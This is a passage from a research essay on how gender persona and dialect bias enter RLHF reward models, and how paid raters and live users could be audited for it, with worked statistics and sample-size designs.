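With s at 1 and λ at 0.1, the average score would have to rise by ten standard deviations. The starting model would essentially never produce an answer that good, so a real training run would stop far short of that. A rise of three standard deviations would reduce the share of warm answers from 50 to 44 percent. Picking the best of 64 answers, as Bansal and colleagues did with their reward models, would reduce the share to about 45 percent.

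If answers to a prompt differ less in quality, the same gap has more effect. When s is 0.3, a rise of three standard deviations is only 0.9, and the share of warm answers does fall to 31 percent. The figure is therefore plausible for prompts with many roughly equal answers, such as a request for a birthday message, but too high for a hard question, where differences in reward come mostly from whether the answer is right.

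The bell curve is an assumption, but it has some support. It implies that reward rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and Bai and colleagues observed approximately this during much of the training they ran at Anthropic.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found a bias in preference data that should act as a tiebreaker in this way. The researchers examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the answer more helpful if it was more typical, meaning that a language model without feedback training gave its wording a higher probability. The paper models reward as true quality plus α times the logarithm of that probability, and estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the language model.

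Under KL-regularized training, this bias toward typical answers raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + α/λ, so common answers become more common. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is why assistants tell the same few jokes. But raters may have preferred the typical answers partly because they were clearer or better organized, since the pairs were matched only on correctness.

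Such a preference could also penalize a dialect without any reaction to the speaker. Language models learn mostly from standard written English, so they probably assign a lower likelihood to wording in African American English.

Much current training doesn't use human judgment. For maths and code, developers can reward answers that pass a check such as a unit test, which gives the same result whoever seems to have written the program. Lambert notes that such rewards are also much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. Persona bias is therefore mainly a concern for advice, conversation and writing, where answers can only be judged by opinion.

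### Why ordinary checks miss it

Collecting more ratings reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about stressed raters. They suppose that these raters favour emotionally validating answers, and calculate that if raters chose such answers 53 percent of the time instead of 50, the learned reward gap would grow by about 0.12. They have not measured the effect in real data.

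A large workforce can be less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and ratings within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. An auditor who treats them as 1,000 independent raters will be far too confident about the size of any bias.

Developers usually test a reward model on ratings held back from training. Those ratings contain the same bias, so a reward model that has learned to give warm answers lower scores will predict them slightly better than one that hasn't. Bai and colleagues used a stricter test. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized an assistant against one model while scoring it with the other. This can expose quirks that only one model learned, but if both halves contain the same bias, both models will score the assistant highly.

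Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

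A persona penalty of 0.2 adds at most 0.01 to the variance of the scores (0.2² × 0.5 × 0.5). If that variance is about 1, the share of variance explained would fall by around one percentage point, which would be easy to miss.

### Taking the bias out again

Once a developer knows that warmth has lost 0.08, the simplest fix is to add 0.08 to the score of every warm answer. Shapira and colleagues derive a similar correction for flattery. It subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop training from making them more common, while otherwise changing the assistant as little as possible.

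Holding flattering answers at their original share is a sensible target, because agreeing with a false belief is always a fault. But warmth is sometimes a virtue, and a correction that held warm answers at their original share would remove any effect of users liking warmth, along with the effect of raters' prejudice.

A developer who has recorded the persona behind each rating can do better by including b as a separate term when training the reward model and dropping that term when scoring new answers. Since the data contain warm answers from both male and female personas, the model can estimate the effects of persona and warmth separately. If every warm answer had come from a female persona, no analysis of the ratings could separate the two.

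An interaction is harder to remove, even with perfect records. Suppose the developer finds that assertive answers score 0.4 lower under the name Emily than under Michael. The developer could treat both assistants equally by scoring every answer as if Michael had written it or as if Emily had. The choice depends on whether raters undervalue assertiveness in women or overvalue it in men, and the developer can't tell which from the ratings alone. For factual questions, the developer could check whether the assertive answers were right more often. For advice about a difficult conversation with a parent, someone has to decide how assertive the assistant should be.

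## Reward models tested on matched dialect texts

The previous calculations predict what a reward model would learn from biased ratings, but they don't show whether existing reward models are biased. Researchers can test this without raters by comparing a reward model's scores for two versions of the same text. The most detailed tests have used dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 public reward models matched texts in standard English and African American English (AAE), which they call African American Language. They found a large preference for standard English when software had written the AAE, but not when people had.

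### Accuracy on translated answers

The main test used RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a model passes if it scores the better one higher. Mire and colleagues removed items that contained computer code, which left 1,843. Software then translated the prompts and answers into AAE using ten grammar rules, such as dropping "is", and ten rules that respell words to imitate pronunciation.

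Average accuracy fell from 78 percent to 74 percent on AAE. All 17 models did worse, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

The drop in accuracy doesn't show that the models penalize AAE. The software translated both answers, so a fixed penalty would have lowered both scores equally and left the ranking unchanged. Accuracy falls only if the translation changes the gap between the good answer's score and the bad one's. The model with the strongest preference for standard English lost 2 points of accuracy, while the one with the weakest preference lost 6.

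Some of the lost accuracy probably comes from the translation itself. One prompt asked for 45 divided by 9. The software turned the correct answer into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", but left the wrong answer, "22.5", unchanged because it contained no words. A reward model then scored the wrong answer higher. Translation can damage a good answer more than a bad one when the good answer is longer, because the software has more chances to make mistakes.

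### Translated dialect and real dialect

Mire and colleagues measured preference directly by comparing each model's scores for the standard and AAE versions of the same answer. On the translated benchmark, all 17 models scored standard English higher, with d (the gap in standard deviations) ranging from 0.44 to 1.03 and averaging 0.68. The researchers then used 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly AAE tweets that someone had rewritten in standard English. On these, d ranged from −0.65 to 0.34 and averaged −0.07. Six models favoured standard English, nine favoured AAE, and two showed no clear preference.

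Translating the benchmark answers into AAE changed their reward more than the reward differed between the standard and AAE versions of the human-written pairs, even though the translation changed the dialect less. A program that estimates how much a text resembles AAE gave the good benchmark answers 0.06 before translation and 0.10 after it. For the human-written pairs, it gave the standard versions 0.19 and the AAE versions 0.39, though it was trained on tweets, which may raise its scores for tweets in general. If the models were reacting mainly to AAE, they should have penalized the human-written AAE more, because it was more distinctive.

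Bad translation probably explains much of the penalty on translated text. The software produced phrases like "other tops of financial crimes" (for "types") and "provite infermation". In an earlier check on social media posts, AAE speakers rated the respelling software 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. It probably works even less well on the formal answers in RewardBench.

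The human-written pairs don't show that the models are unbiased, though. In those pairs the AAE is the original and the standard English is the rewrite, while the benchmark rewrites standard English into AAE. If reward models give lower scores to any rewritten text, the benchmark exaggerates the penalty for AAE and the human-written pairs understate it. The tweets also weren't answers to anything, so the researchers had to leave the prompt blank, and nobody knows how that affects the scores.

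Mire and colleagues also tested whether the models favoured answers in the user's own dialect. The average preference for a standard English answer was 0.62 when the prompt was in standard English and 0.57 when it was in AAE. Favouring standard English answers to AAE prompts isn't necessarily wrong, since most AAE speakers in the experiment by Basoah and colleagues also preferred a standard English assistant. But a model that had learned what AAE speakers want would probably respond more to the dialect of the prompt.

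### Dialect in the question

In *The Dialect Tax*, the Oxford computer scientist Elle (2026) varied the dialect of the question instead of the answer. Ten reward models scored the correct answers to 1,200 reasoning problems, each worded once in standard English and once in AAE. On average, answers to programming problems scored 0.43 higher when the question was in standard English, but answers to logic problems scored 0.08 higher, and answers to planning problems 0.14 higher, when it was in AAE. There was no clear difference for maths problems. These effects were all small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

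These results are hard to reconcile with a general penalty for AAE, but they provide little evidence about what an assistant would learn, because a bonus that depends only on the prompt cancels during training. AAE in the question would matter if it narrowed the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers. The experiment can't show whether it does, because the models scored only right answers.

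Elle also had the models score single words and word fragments as answers to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Items that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored an average of 0.27 standard deviations higher than items that appeared only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Elle concludes that the models react to context more than to dialect words themselves. But these words aren't matched pairs, and "Calculate" is a poor answer to the question regardless of dialect. The result is mainly evidence that the models don't simply penalize dialect words wherever they appear.

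### Would any unusual wording do the same?

A reward model may score AAE differently because raters disliked it, because the model learned to associate AAE with bad things before it was trained on any ratings, or because the wording is unfamiliar to the model. Mire and colleagues couldn't test the last explanation because they didn't compare AAE with other unfamiliar text.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should leave the ranking of the answers unchanged, such as adding typos or paraphrasing. When another AI model paraphrased the text in ordinary English, a conventionally trained reward model lost 5 points of accuracy on chat, 7 on harder chat, 12 on safety and 5 on reasoning. The average loss in the African American English test was 4 points. The two studies used different reward models, so the comparison is rough, but a reward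 model can clearly lose that much accuracy without reacting to dialect.

AAE is less familiar to language models. Elle found that nine models had a higher prediction error on AAE text than on standard English, equivalent to about 43 percent less probability per token (a word or part of a word). By another measure, how training on a text would change the model, AAE differed from standard English about as much as standard English did when 15 percent of its characters were missing.

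But unfamiliarity may not be the whole explanation. Rewriting the reasoning problems in AAE lowered language models' accuracy at solving them by 3.1 points, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by 1.2 points or less. This test measured how well models solve problems, not how they score answers, and the AAE wording may have made some problems less clear.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues also trained the reward model to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. On chat items, the average loss in accuracy across all the alterations fell from 15.3 points to 7.9, but accuracy on the original items also fell, from 93.6 to 90.5 percent. A developer could do the same with matched dialect texts. This would suit a score for correctness, but it would erase any real preference about dialect.

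### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it has associations before it is trained on any ratings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that these associations can survive that training. Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". When two models from the same developer, trained on the same ratings, scored answers about the greatest thing ever, one gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom" and the other to versions of "Love".

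The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points with identical ratings and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In other runs, about 100,000 comparisons mostly removed it, but that amount didn't close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen.

Common stereotypes associate achievement with men and warmth with women, so the choice of starting model could affect how an assistant is rewarded for sounding masculine or feminine, even if the raters have no such bias. Christian and colleagues didn't test dialects or personas.

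Two of the reward models in the AAE test, built on Mistral and Gemma, were trained on the same public data. Their preferences for standard English were 1.03 and 0.58 on the translated text, and 0.08 and −0.17 on the human-written pairs. This crude comparison suggests that the starting model matters, although the two also differed in size. The ratings or the training method must matter too, because four reward models built on the same version of Llama, with different training data, ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 on the translated text and from −0.26 to 0.25 on the human-written pairs.

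*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) argues that dialect bias comes from pretraining. All ten language models in the study associated AAE with more negative adjectives when describing a roommate, and nine did when describing a neighbour. The models came from several parts of the world, so the paper attributes the bias to the web text they share. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) uses similar reasoning to suggest that the bias comes from the public ratings used to train reward models. The study tested reward models of several designs, and all of them showed bias when short phrases identifying a person's race or gender were changed. Both arguments are weak, because models can share both web text and later training practices.

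### Anthropic's check in 2022

In 2022, Bai and colleagues had Anthropic's reward models score sentences such as "The CEO was a lady", using 76 occupations, 12 pairs of gendered terms, and both past and present tense. They compared the score gaps between matching terms, such as "lady" and "gentleman", with the gaps between terms of the same gender, such as "gentleman" and "boyfriend". The gaps within a gender varied at least as much as those between genders, so Bai and colleagues concluded that the models had no substantial gender bias.

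This was a reasonable early check, but it could easily miss a small bias. Sentences like "The CEO was a boyfriend" are strange, so scores will vary a lot within a gender for reasons unrelated to bias. If the gaps between matching terms had a standard deviation of 1 logit, a consistent penalty of 0.2 logits for female terms would barely show in a graph of the gaps. Averaging all 1,824 gaps would reveal it, since the standard error would be about 0.02 if the gaps were independent. The check also varied only who the sentence was about, so it didn't test for bias triggered by who seemed to be speaking.

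The same paper found that the finished assistant's associations between gender and occupation closely matched those of the language model it came from. The associations were stronger after RLHF, about as strong as those of the earlier model when it was set to choose likely words more often. This suggests that the assistant inherited the bias and that training strengthened it.

Later training can also add bias. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) measured how often a model made a character female when the prompt didn't specify a gender. Compared with the original language model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferences, and 3.14 times as high after training on tasks with checkable answers. On a logarithmic scale, nearly three-quarters of the total increase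 occurred during training on example answers, before the model saw any preference data.

### What the ratings could have taught

Raters can directly teach a reward model to penalize AAE only if they see some. Mire and colleagues estimated how much AAE was in the public ratings data behind 13 of the models they tested. The average scores for resemblance to AAE were 0.05 to 0.08, about the same as for the standard English answers in RewardBench. The raters had probably seen very little AAE, so their reactions to it are unlikely to explain much of the penalty. They could still have taught the penalty indirectly by rewarding polished, formal wording, a preference the model may then have applied to AAE.

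Some of the raters may also have been language models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 19 language models judged texts in AAE and standard English. All 19 rated AAE as less professional and its writers as less educated, and 16 rated the writers as less intelligent. A company that replaces human raters with AI to avoid prejudice may therefore introduce bias against AAE.

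Recruiting more AAE speakers as raters would help if the bias comes from the ratings, but it might do little if the bias comes from pretraining. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) raises the same concern about content moderation, where the judgments of the models it studied differed most from those of the largest group of annotators.

### Comparing speech judges with listeners

Neither dialect study asked people to rate the texts, so neither can show whether the reward models reproduced human preferences or introduced new ones. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judgements of speech. It tested six AI systems that judge speech quality, including one conventional reward model. Five could compare two clips, and the table shows their average choices alongside those of 15 human listeners, with a tie counted as half a choice.

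| Clip with the changed feature | Chosen by AI judges | Chosen by listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Same meaning in richer wording | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Happy instead of neutral delivery | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad instead of neutral delivery | 40.3% | 21.7% |

The judges' preference for louder speech was no stronger than the listeners', so it could have come from human ratings. Their preference for richer wording was much stronger, which suggests something else contributed. The listeners heard only 12 to 18 pairs of each kind, so small differences in the table mean little.

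These shortcuts could create a persona bias even in a judge that doesn't react to gender or accent. If a company records its female voice more quietly than its male voice, a judge that rewards loudness will favour the male one. Huo and colleagues found no preference for male or female speakers, or for North American or British accents. But their synthetic clips imitated only ten speakers, and they caution that these results don't guarantee fairness in general.

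The judges' explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem. One judge preferred the louder clip, but its explanations discussed naturalness and prosody and never used words like "loud" or "volume".

### An experiment that could find the source

Mire and colleagues tested finished reward models that differed in their starting models, ratings and training methods at once. Elle also didn't train any models, and says the study therefore can't identify where the bias enters. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train reward models themselves and change one thing at a time.

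Researchers could randomly divide raters into two groups and have both rate the same set of answers. One group would see each answer under a name, Emily or Michael, and the other would see no name. After the rating, the researchers would attach names at random to the second group's answers. Both sets of training data would contain the same text, including names, but only the first group's ratings could reflect a reaction to them. Some comparisons would need to show different names on the two answers, because a fixed penalty for a name would cancel if both answers carried it.

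The researchers would train one reward model on each set, using the same language model and settings, and test both on new matched pairs. Suppose the first model scores Emily's answers 0.25 lower than Michael's, and the second scores them 0.05 lower. The raters' reaction to the names would account for 0.20 of the penalty. The remaining 0.05 probably came from the language model, because the second model's training ratings gave no support for it. Training is partly random, so the researchers would need to repeat it several times to be sure that such differences weren't due to chance.

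For dialect, the second group would read every answer in standard English, and the researchers would attach some of those ratings to AAE versions. AAE speakers should write or check these versions, or the experiment would again measure bad translation. A further test would use standard English with random characters inserted. Elle found that inserting them at a rate of 5 percent made the reasoning problems about as hard for language models to predict as AAE did. The insertions raised a standard measure of this difficulty by a factor of 1.58, compared with 1.65 for AAE.

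| Source of the penalty | What the experiment would find |
|---|---|
| Raters' reactions to the cue | A larger penalty in the model trained on ratings from people who saw it |
| Associations from pretraining | A penalty in both models, which changes with the starting language model |
| Unfamiliar wording | A similar penalty for equally surprising text that isn't in a dialect |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Unfamiliarity also comes partly from pretraining, since a model trained on little AAE assigns it low probability. The test with random characters would distinguish the general effect of unfamiliarity from specific associations with AAE.

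At full scale, the ratings alone would cost $200,000 if each group made 100,000 comparisons at a dollar each. That is roughly the number of comparisons that mostly closed the gap between Llama and Gemma. A smaller version could still estimate the raters' contribution, but it would probably exaggerate how much inherited bias remains in a commercial reward model trained on more data.

Developers can get a clue to a penalty's source with less work by testing a reward model on matched pairs at several points during training. Christian and colleagues found that the inherited difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma was widest at the start and then shrank. A penalty learned from raters should instead start small and grow as the model trains on more of their ratings.

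## A worked design for auditing raters and users

No AI laboratory or data vendor appears to have published an audit that shows people the same answers under different assistant personas and compares their ratings. The closest is the study described in OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, which covered 66 tasks and six language models, but it varied the user's name instead of the assistant's persona and measured the answers instead of people's ratings of them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have proposed an audit for the effects of raters' stress, but they haven't run it, and it would test the text that trained models write, not the raters.

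The two audits below are therefore proposals, one for paid raters who judge stored answers and the other for users in live conversations. Each sample size is calculated to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect in question.

Experiments on authorship provide a precedent for the basic design. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI judges compared human and AI writing with no labels, with true labels and with the labels swapped. They chose the AI's text 49.7 percent of the time without labels, 39.6 percent with true labels and 62.7 percent with swapped labels, so swapping the labels made a difference of 23 points. A company that uses AI judges could audit them the same way at little cost, because a judge that starts afresh each time can score the same answer under every name. Human raters remember what they have read, so auditing them requires a more careful design.

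### A proposed audit of raters

Suppose a company wants to know whether its raters mark answers down when the assistant has a female name. It picks 3,500 stored answers and 700 raters. Each rater gives a thumbs up or down to 100 answers, in four batches of 25. Each batch appears to come from a different assistant. Two of the assistants have female names and two have male names, and they appear in random order. Software assigns the answers so that 20 raters see each one, ten under a female name and ten under a male name. No rater sees the same answer twice.

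Changing the name only between batches draws less attention to it than changing it with every answer, but a rater's mood or standards might drift from one batch to the next. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) found no such drift when people scored 20 pairs of answers in a row, and the random order guards against it anyway.

The stored answers should vary clearly in quality and include some that raters can check, such as arithmetic, and some that they usually can't, such as a diagnosis. The audit should use the company's normal instructions and rating scale, because a different scale could change the gap.

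The analyst then fits a model to all 70,000 ratings at once:

logit P(thumbs up) = a + t + (β + g)·p + v

Here a is the answer's quality as judged by raters in general, t is how generous this rater is, and p is 1 if the assistant has a female name and 0 if it has a male one. β is the average gap between ratings under female and male names, and g is how far this rater's own gap differs from that average. v is the effect of the particular name compared with others of the same gender.

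Statisticians call t a random intercept and g a random slope. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how people label hateful and offensive text, gave each annotator a random intercept but no random slopes. Omitting random slopes would be a mistake in a persona audit, because the model would adjust for harsh raters but estimate a single reaction to a female name for everyone, so opposing biases would cancel out and go undetected.

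Including the term for each answer removes some noise, since a rater may happen to get better answers under one name. The benefit is limited because raters disagree so much. In the text half of the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, differences between answers accounted for only 24 percent of the variation in individual scores. An answer's average score needed about nine raters to become fairly reliable.

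### Pairs of answers

Companies that train on pairwise comparisons need to audit those too. Each pair of answers needs four versions, each shown to different raters. Suppose answer A is assertive and answer B is equally good but tentative. Suppose also that raters take 0.2 logits off any answer under a female name, and another 0.4 if that answer is assertive.

| Name on A (assertive) | Name on B (tentative) | Raters who choose A |
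|---|---|---|
| Michael | Michael | 50% |
| Emily | Emily | 40% |
| Michael | Emily | 55% |
| Emily | Michael | 35% |

The fixed penalty cancels in the first two rows, so the 10-point difference between them comes entirely from the interaction. In the third row, Emily's name is on the tentative answer, and the fixed penalty raises A's share from 50 to 55 percent. In the last row, both penalties lower A's share.

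Detecting the interaction takes about 390 comparisons in each of the first two rows. Detecting the fixed penalty takes about 1,560 comparisons in each of the first and third rows, because a 5-point difference needs roughly four times as much data as a 10-point one. If one answer is clearly better, raters will mostly choose it whatever the names, so the auditor should pick pairs close in quality. The software should also vary which answer comes first, because Broukhim and colleagues found that people scored the second answer 2.6 points higher out of 100.

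### What 100 ratings reveal about one rater

With 100 thumbs ratings, a rater judges 50 answers under female names and 50 under male ones. If the rater approves of 80 percent, the standard error of the gap between the two is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points

Suppose the raters' true gaps have a standard deviation of 3 points. The estimated gaps will then have a variance of about 73, of which 64 (8²) is noise and 9 (3²) is real. An estimate for one rater is mostly luck, and the best guess at that rater's true gap lies much closer to the average. *PEBS* (2026), a method for calibrating reward models to individual raters, uses the standard formula for this adjustment, known as shrinkage:

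best guess = w × (the rater's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the average gap)

w = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

In this case w is 9/73, or about an eighth. Suppose the average gap is zero and one rater approves of Emily's answers 16 points less often than Michael's. The best guess at that rater's true gap is only 2 points. If the true gaps follow a bell curve, there is about a one-in-four chance that the rater favours female names or has no bias.

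Adjusting for the quality of each answer would cut the standard error to perhaps 7 points, if thumbs are about as consistent as the scores in the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues. The weight would still be only about a sixth. Each rater would have to judge around 540 answers to raise it to a half.

If a company dropped the tenth of its raters with the largest estimated penalties, it would reduce the average bias by about 0.2 points. Those raters' estimated gaps would be about 15 points worse than average, but their true gaps would be only about 1.9 points worse, and roughly a quarter of them would be no more biased than the typical rater.

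Employers are easier to assess than raters, because researchers can send an employer far more applications than they can give a rater answers to rate. Even so, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) sorted 97 employers into only four grades for racial bias, which limited the chance of ranking a random pair of them in the wrong order to 5 percent.

The audit can still measure how much raters differ as a group. With 700 raters, the estimate of the real variance would be 9 with a standard error of about 4, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the variance. Fewer raters would be enough if each gave more ratings.

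| | 700 raters, 100 ratings each | 60 raters, 400 ratings each |
|---|---|---|
| Total ratings | 70,000 | 24,000 |
| Standard error of one rater's gap | 8 points | 4 points |
| Weight on a rater's own estimate | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Smallest average gap it would probably detect | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Wages for text answers | $9,200 | $3,200 |

The wage estimates use the $12 an hour that Broukhim and colleagues paid, and expert raters would cost far more. Their participants took 79 seconds to judge a pair of written answers and 136 seconds to judge a spoken pair. Dividing the cost of each pair by two gives about 13 cents per written answer and 23 cents per spoken answer.

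The smaller design is cheaper and measures spread about as well, but sixty people may not represent a workforce of thousands, and someone who judges 400 answers has more time to work out what the study is about. The larger design also allows useful comparisons between groups. If two vendors supplied 350 raters each, the company could detect a difference of about 1.8 points between their average gaps.

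All of this requires the company to record who gave each rating and what name was on the screen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often lack reliable rater IDs, in which case nobody can estimate the spread afterwards.

### Different cues can give different answers

One female name and one male name aren't enough, because names of the same gender can differ in appeal. If they differ with a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing one female name with one male name adds an error of 2.8 points. With 20 names per gender, the error falls to 0.6. The same problem arises in hiring audits. In the large American one, Kline and colleagues used 19 first names for each combination of race and gender and never sent the same full name to a company twice. An audit of AI ratings needs at least as many voices as names, preferably from several speech systems. Broukhim and colleagues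 repeated part of their experiment with three more voices, two of them from other software.

An audit that varies only names tests just one kind of cue, however many names it uses. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, gave three language models a total of 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. Each prompt signaled the user's race or gender through a name, an explicit label, earlier conversations or, for race, a dialect. The researchers measured how each cue changed the answers to each prompt, then checked whether different cues for the same group had the same effects.

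Different lists of names had nearly identical effects, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.84 between names and explicit labels, but only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. The cue could also change the direction of the bias. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, Black users got more favourable answers than white users with some cues and less favourable answers with others.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested six cues on seven models. Their results were somewhat more reassuring, because average responses were strongly correlated across cues. But the gaps between groups still depended on the cue, and stating the user's identity outright produced more bias than subtler hints did. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from one cue, especially one that real users would rarely provide.

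Both studies tested how models treat users, so they can't show whether human raters are equally inconsistent. Raters may be, since Han and colleagues' experiments on AI managers found no effect of gender when a text called the manager "she" or "he", but a clear one when participants saw a face.

An auditor should therefore test names, gender labels and voices separately and report a result for each. A test of names alone can show that raters penalize female names by 2 points, but concluding that they are biased against women would require similar results from several cues. Each extra cue requires another 24,000 to 70,000 ratings, so a company with a limited budget should start with the cue that its own raters or users encounter.

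### Checking that raters noticed, and whether they guessed

If no gap appears, the raters may be unbiased, or they may not have noticed the name. At the end of the last batch, the auditor should ask each rater to recall the assistant's name and say whether it suggested a man or a woman. Suppose only 60 percent noticed the name, and only they penalized female names, by 0.2 logits. The average penalty across all raters would be about 0.12 logits. The auditor should use that average to estimate the harm to the company's data, provided the company's normal screen makes the name as visible as the audit did. The 0.2 figure better predicts the effect of a redesign that made the name more prominent.

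The auditor shouldn't drop the raters who failed to notice, because noticing could depend on the name. Tests for carelessness are safer before any name appears. Broukhim and colleagues put theirs at the start, asking people to choose between a sensible answer and an obviously nonsensical one. About 9 percent of those judging text and 13 percent of those judging speech failed.

Raters who guess the purpose may hide their bias, or exaggerate their fairness by favouring Emily. One defence is to also vary other features, such as the assistant's icon and colour scheme, so that the name isn't the obvious subject of the study. Kline and colleagues did something similar with résumés, listing an LGBTQ club on some and an academic or political club on others. This also let them separate the effect of sexual orientation from the effect of belonging to any club.

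A second defence is to analyse the first batch on its own, since raters haven't yet seen the name change. This compares different people, some of whom are more generous than others. If their usual approval rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, the first batches from 700 raters would be enough to detect an average gap of about 2.7 points. If the gap is 3 points in the first batch and zero afterwards, raters probably worked out what was being tested. After the ratings are in, the auditor should also ask raters what they thought the study was about.

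A result that is "not statistically significant" is weak evidence that there is no bias, because a small study can miss a real one. A company can instead choose in advance a gap that would be too small to matter, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, did this to compare answers written in the style of a friend or a therapist. The limit was half a point on the rating scale. The friend-style answers scored 0.10 higher for helpfulness, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.27, so the researchers could conclude that any difference was below the limit.

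For the 700 raters, a reasonable limit on the gap might be 1 percentage point. An estimated gap of 0.2 points would have a 90 percent interval from about −0.3 to 0.7, which is within that limit. The company should publicly register the limit and the analysis beforehand, so it can't choose a more favorable limit after seeing the results.

### A proposed audit of users

Raters know they are being paid to judge, so a company has to run the experiment in its product to learn how ordinary users react. The interface shows each user a randomly chosen name for the assistant but doesn't pass it to the model, as with the masked sales agents at the travel agency. The company then compares the thumbs ratings across names.

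The outcome is a share of thumbs up, so the sample size depends on how common they are. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 563,612 ratings that users gave Anthropic's Claude between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these, 79.8 percent were thumbs up, with monthly figures from 73 to 84 percent. If approval is 80 percent under male names, a penalty of 0.1 standard deviations for female names would reduce it to about 77 percent. The number of ratings needed under each set of names is:

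n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap.

Most users never rate anything. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found that Google developers rated 0.6 percent of an internal coding assistant's answers and 2 percent of their conversations with it. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users rated fewer than 2 percent of an AI research tool's reports. If users rate 1 percent of conversations, collecting 2,940 ratings requires 294,000 conversations.

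| Approval rates to tell apart | Ratings per group | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 77% | 2,940 | 294,000 |
| 80% and 78% | 6,500 | 650,000 |
| 80% and 79% | 25,600 | 2.6 million |

These numbers are manageable for a large company. When Han and colleagues tested chatbots trained on users' heart reactions at Meta, each version answered at least a million prompts.

The company also has to decide whether to draw a name for each conversation or for each user. The software-agent tests in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) assigned versions by conversation, so the same person could meet several. That is efficient, but users would find it strange if their assistant's name changed between conversations. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a live test of a design tool that assigned versions by user. The test began with 1 percent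 of users on each version for four days before expanding to 10 percent. Starting small limits the damage if something goes wrong.

Assigning names by user makes the sample less informative, because ratings from the same person tend to be similar. If each user who rates gives three ratings with a correlation of 0.3, the company needs 1.6 times as many ratings, or about 4,700 per group.

New users are better subjects for this experiment than people who already know the assistant by another name. Voice may be easier to vary than name, since the company can randomize the default voice. Some users will change it, so the analysis should compare users by the voice they were assigned, even if they switched. If randomizing the default changes the gender of the voice for only half of users, the measured gap will halve and the company will need four times as many ratings to detect it.

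### Who chooses to rate

Users who press a thumbs button are an unrepresentative group. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites one deployed AI system where 34 percent of ratings were positive, although an estimated 83 percent of answers were good, because dissatisfied users were far more likely to respond.

Random assignment doesn't fully solve this problem, because the name can change who responds. Suppose 90 percent of users are satisfied under either name, and 0.9 percent of the satisfied users press thumbs up. Among dissatisfied users, 2 percent press thumbs down under Michael's name and 2.4 percent under Emily's, perhaps because they feel freer to complain about a woman.

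| Per 1,000 conversations | Michael | Emily |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Thumbs down | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Share of ratings that are positive | 80% | 77% |

Nobody in this example thinks less of Emily's answers, yet her approval rate is 3 points lower. The auditor can get closer to the cause by counting thumbs per 1,000 conversations, as the design-tool researchers did per 1,000 screens, because this keeps users who didn't rate in the calculation. Here the auditor would find that Emily gets just as many thumbs up and 20 percent more thumbs down, but still couldn't tell whether more users were unhappy or unhappy users were more likely to give a thumbs down.

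The distinction may not matter for training, because a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings learns from the complaints either way. It matters if the company wants to know whether people trust Emily less.

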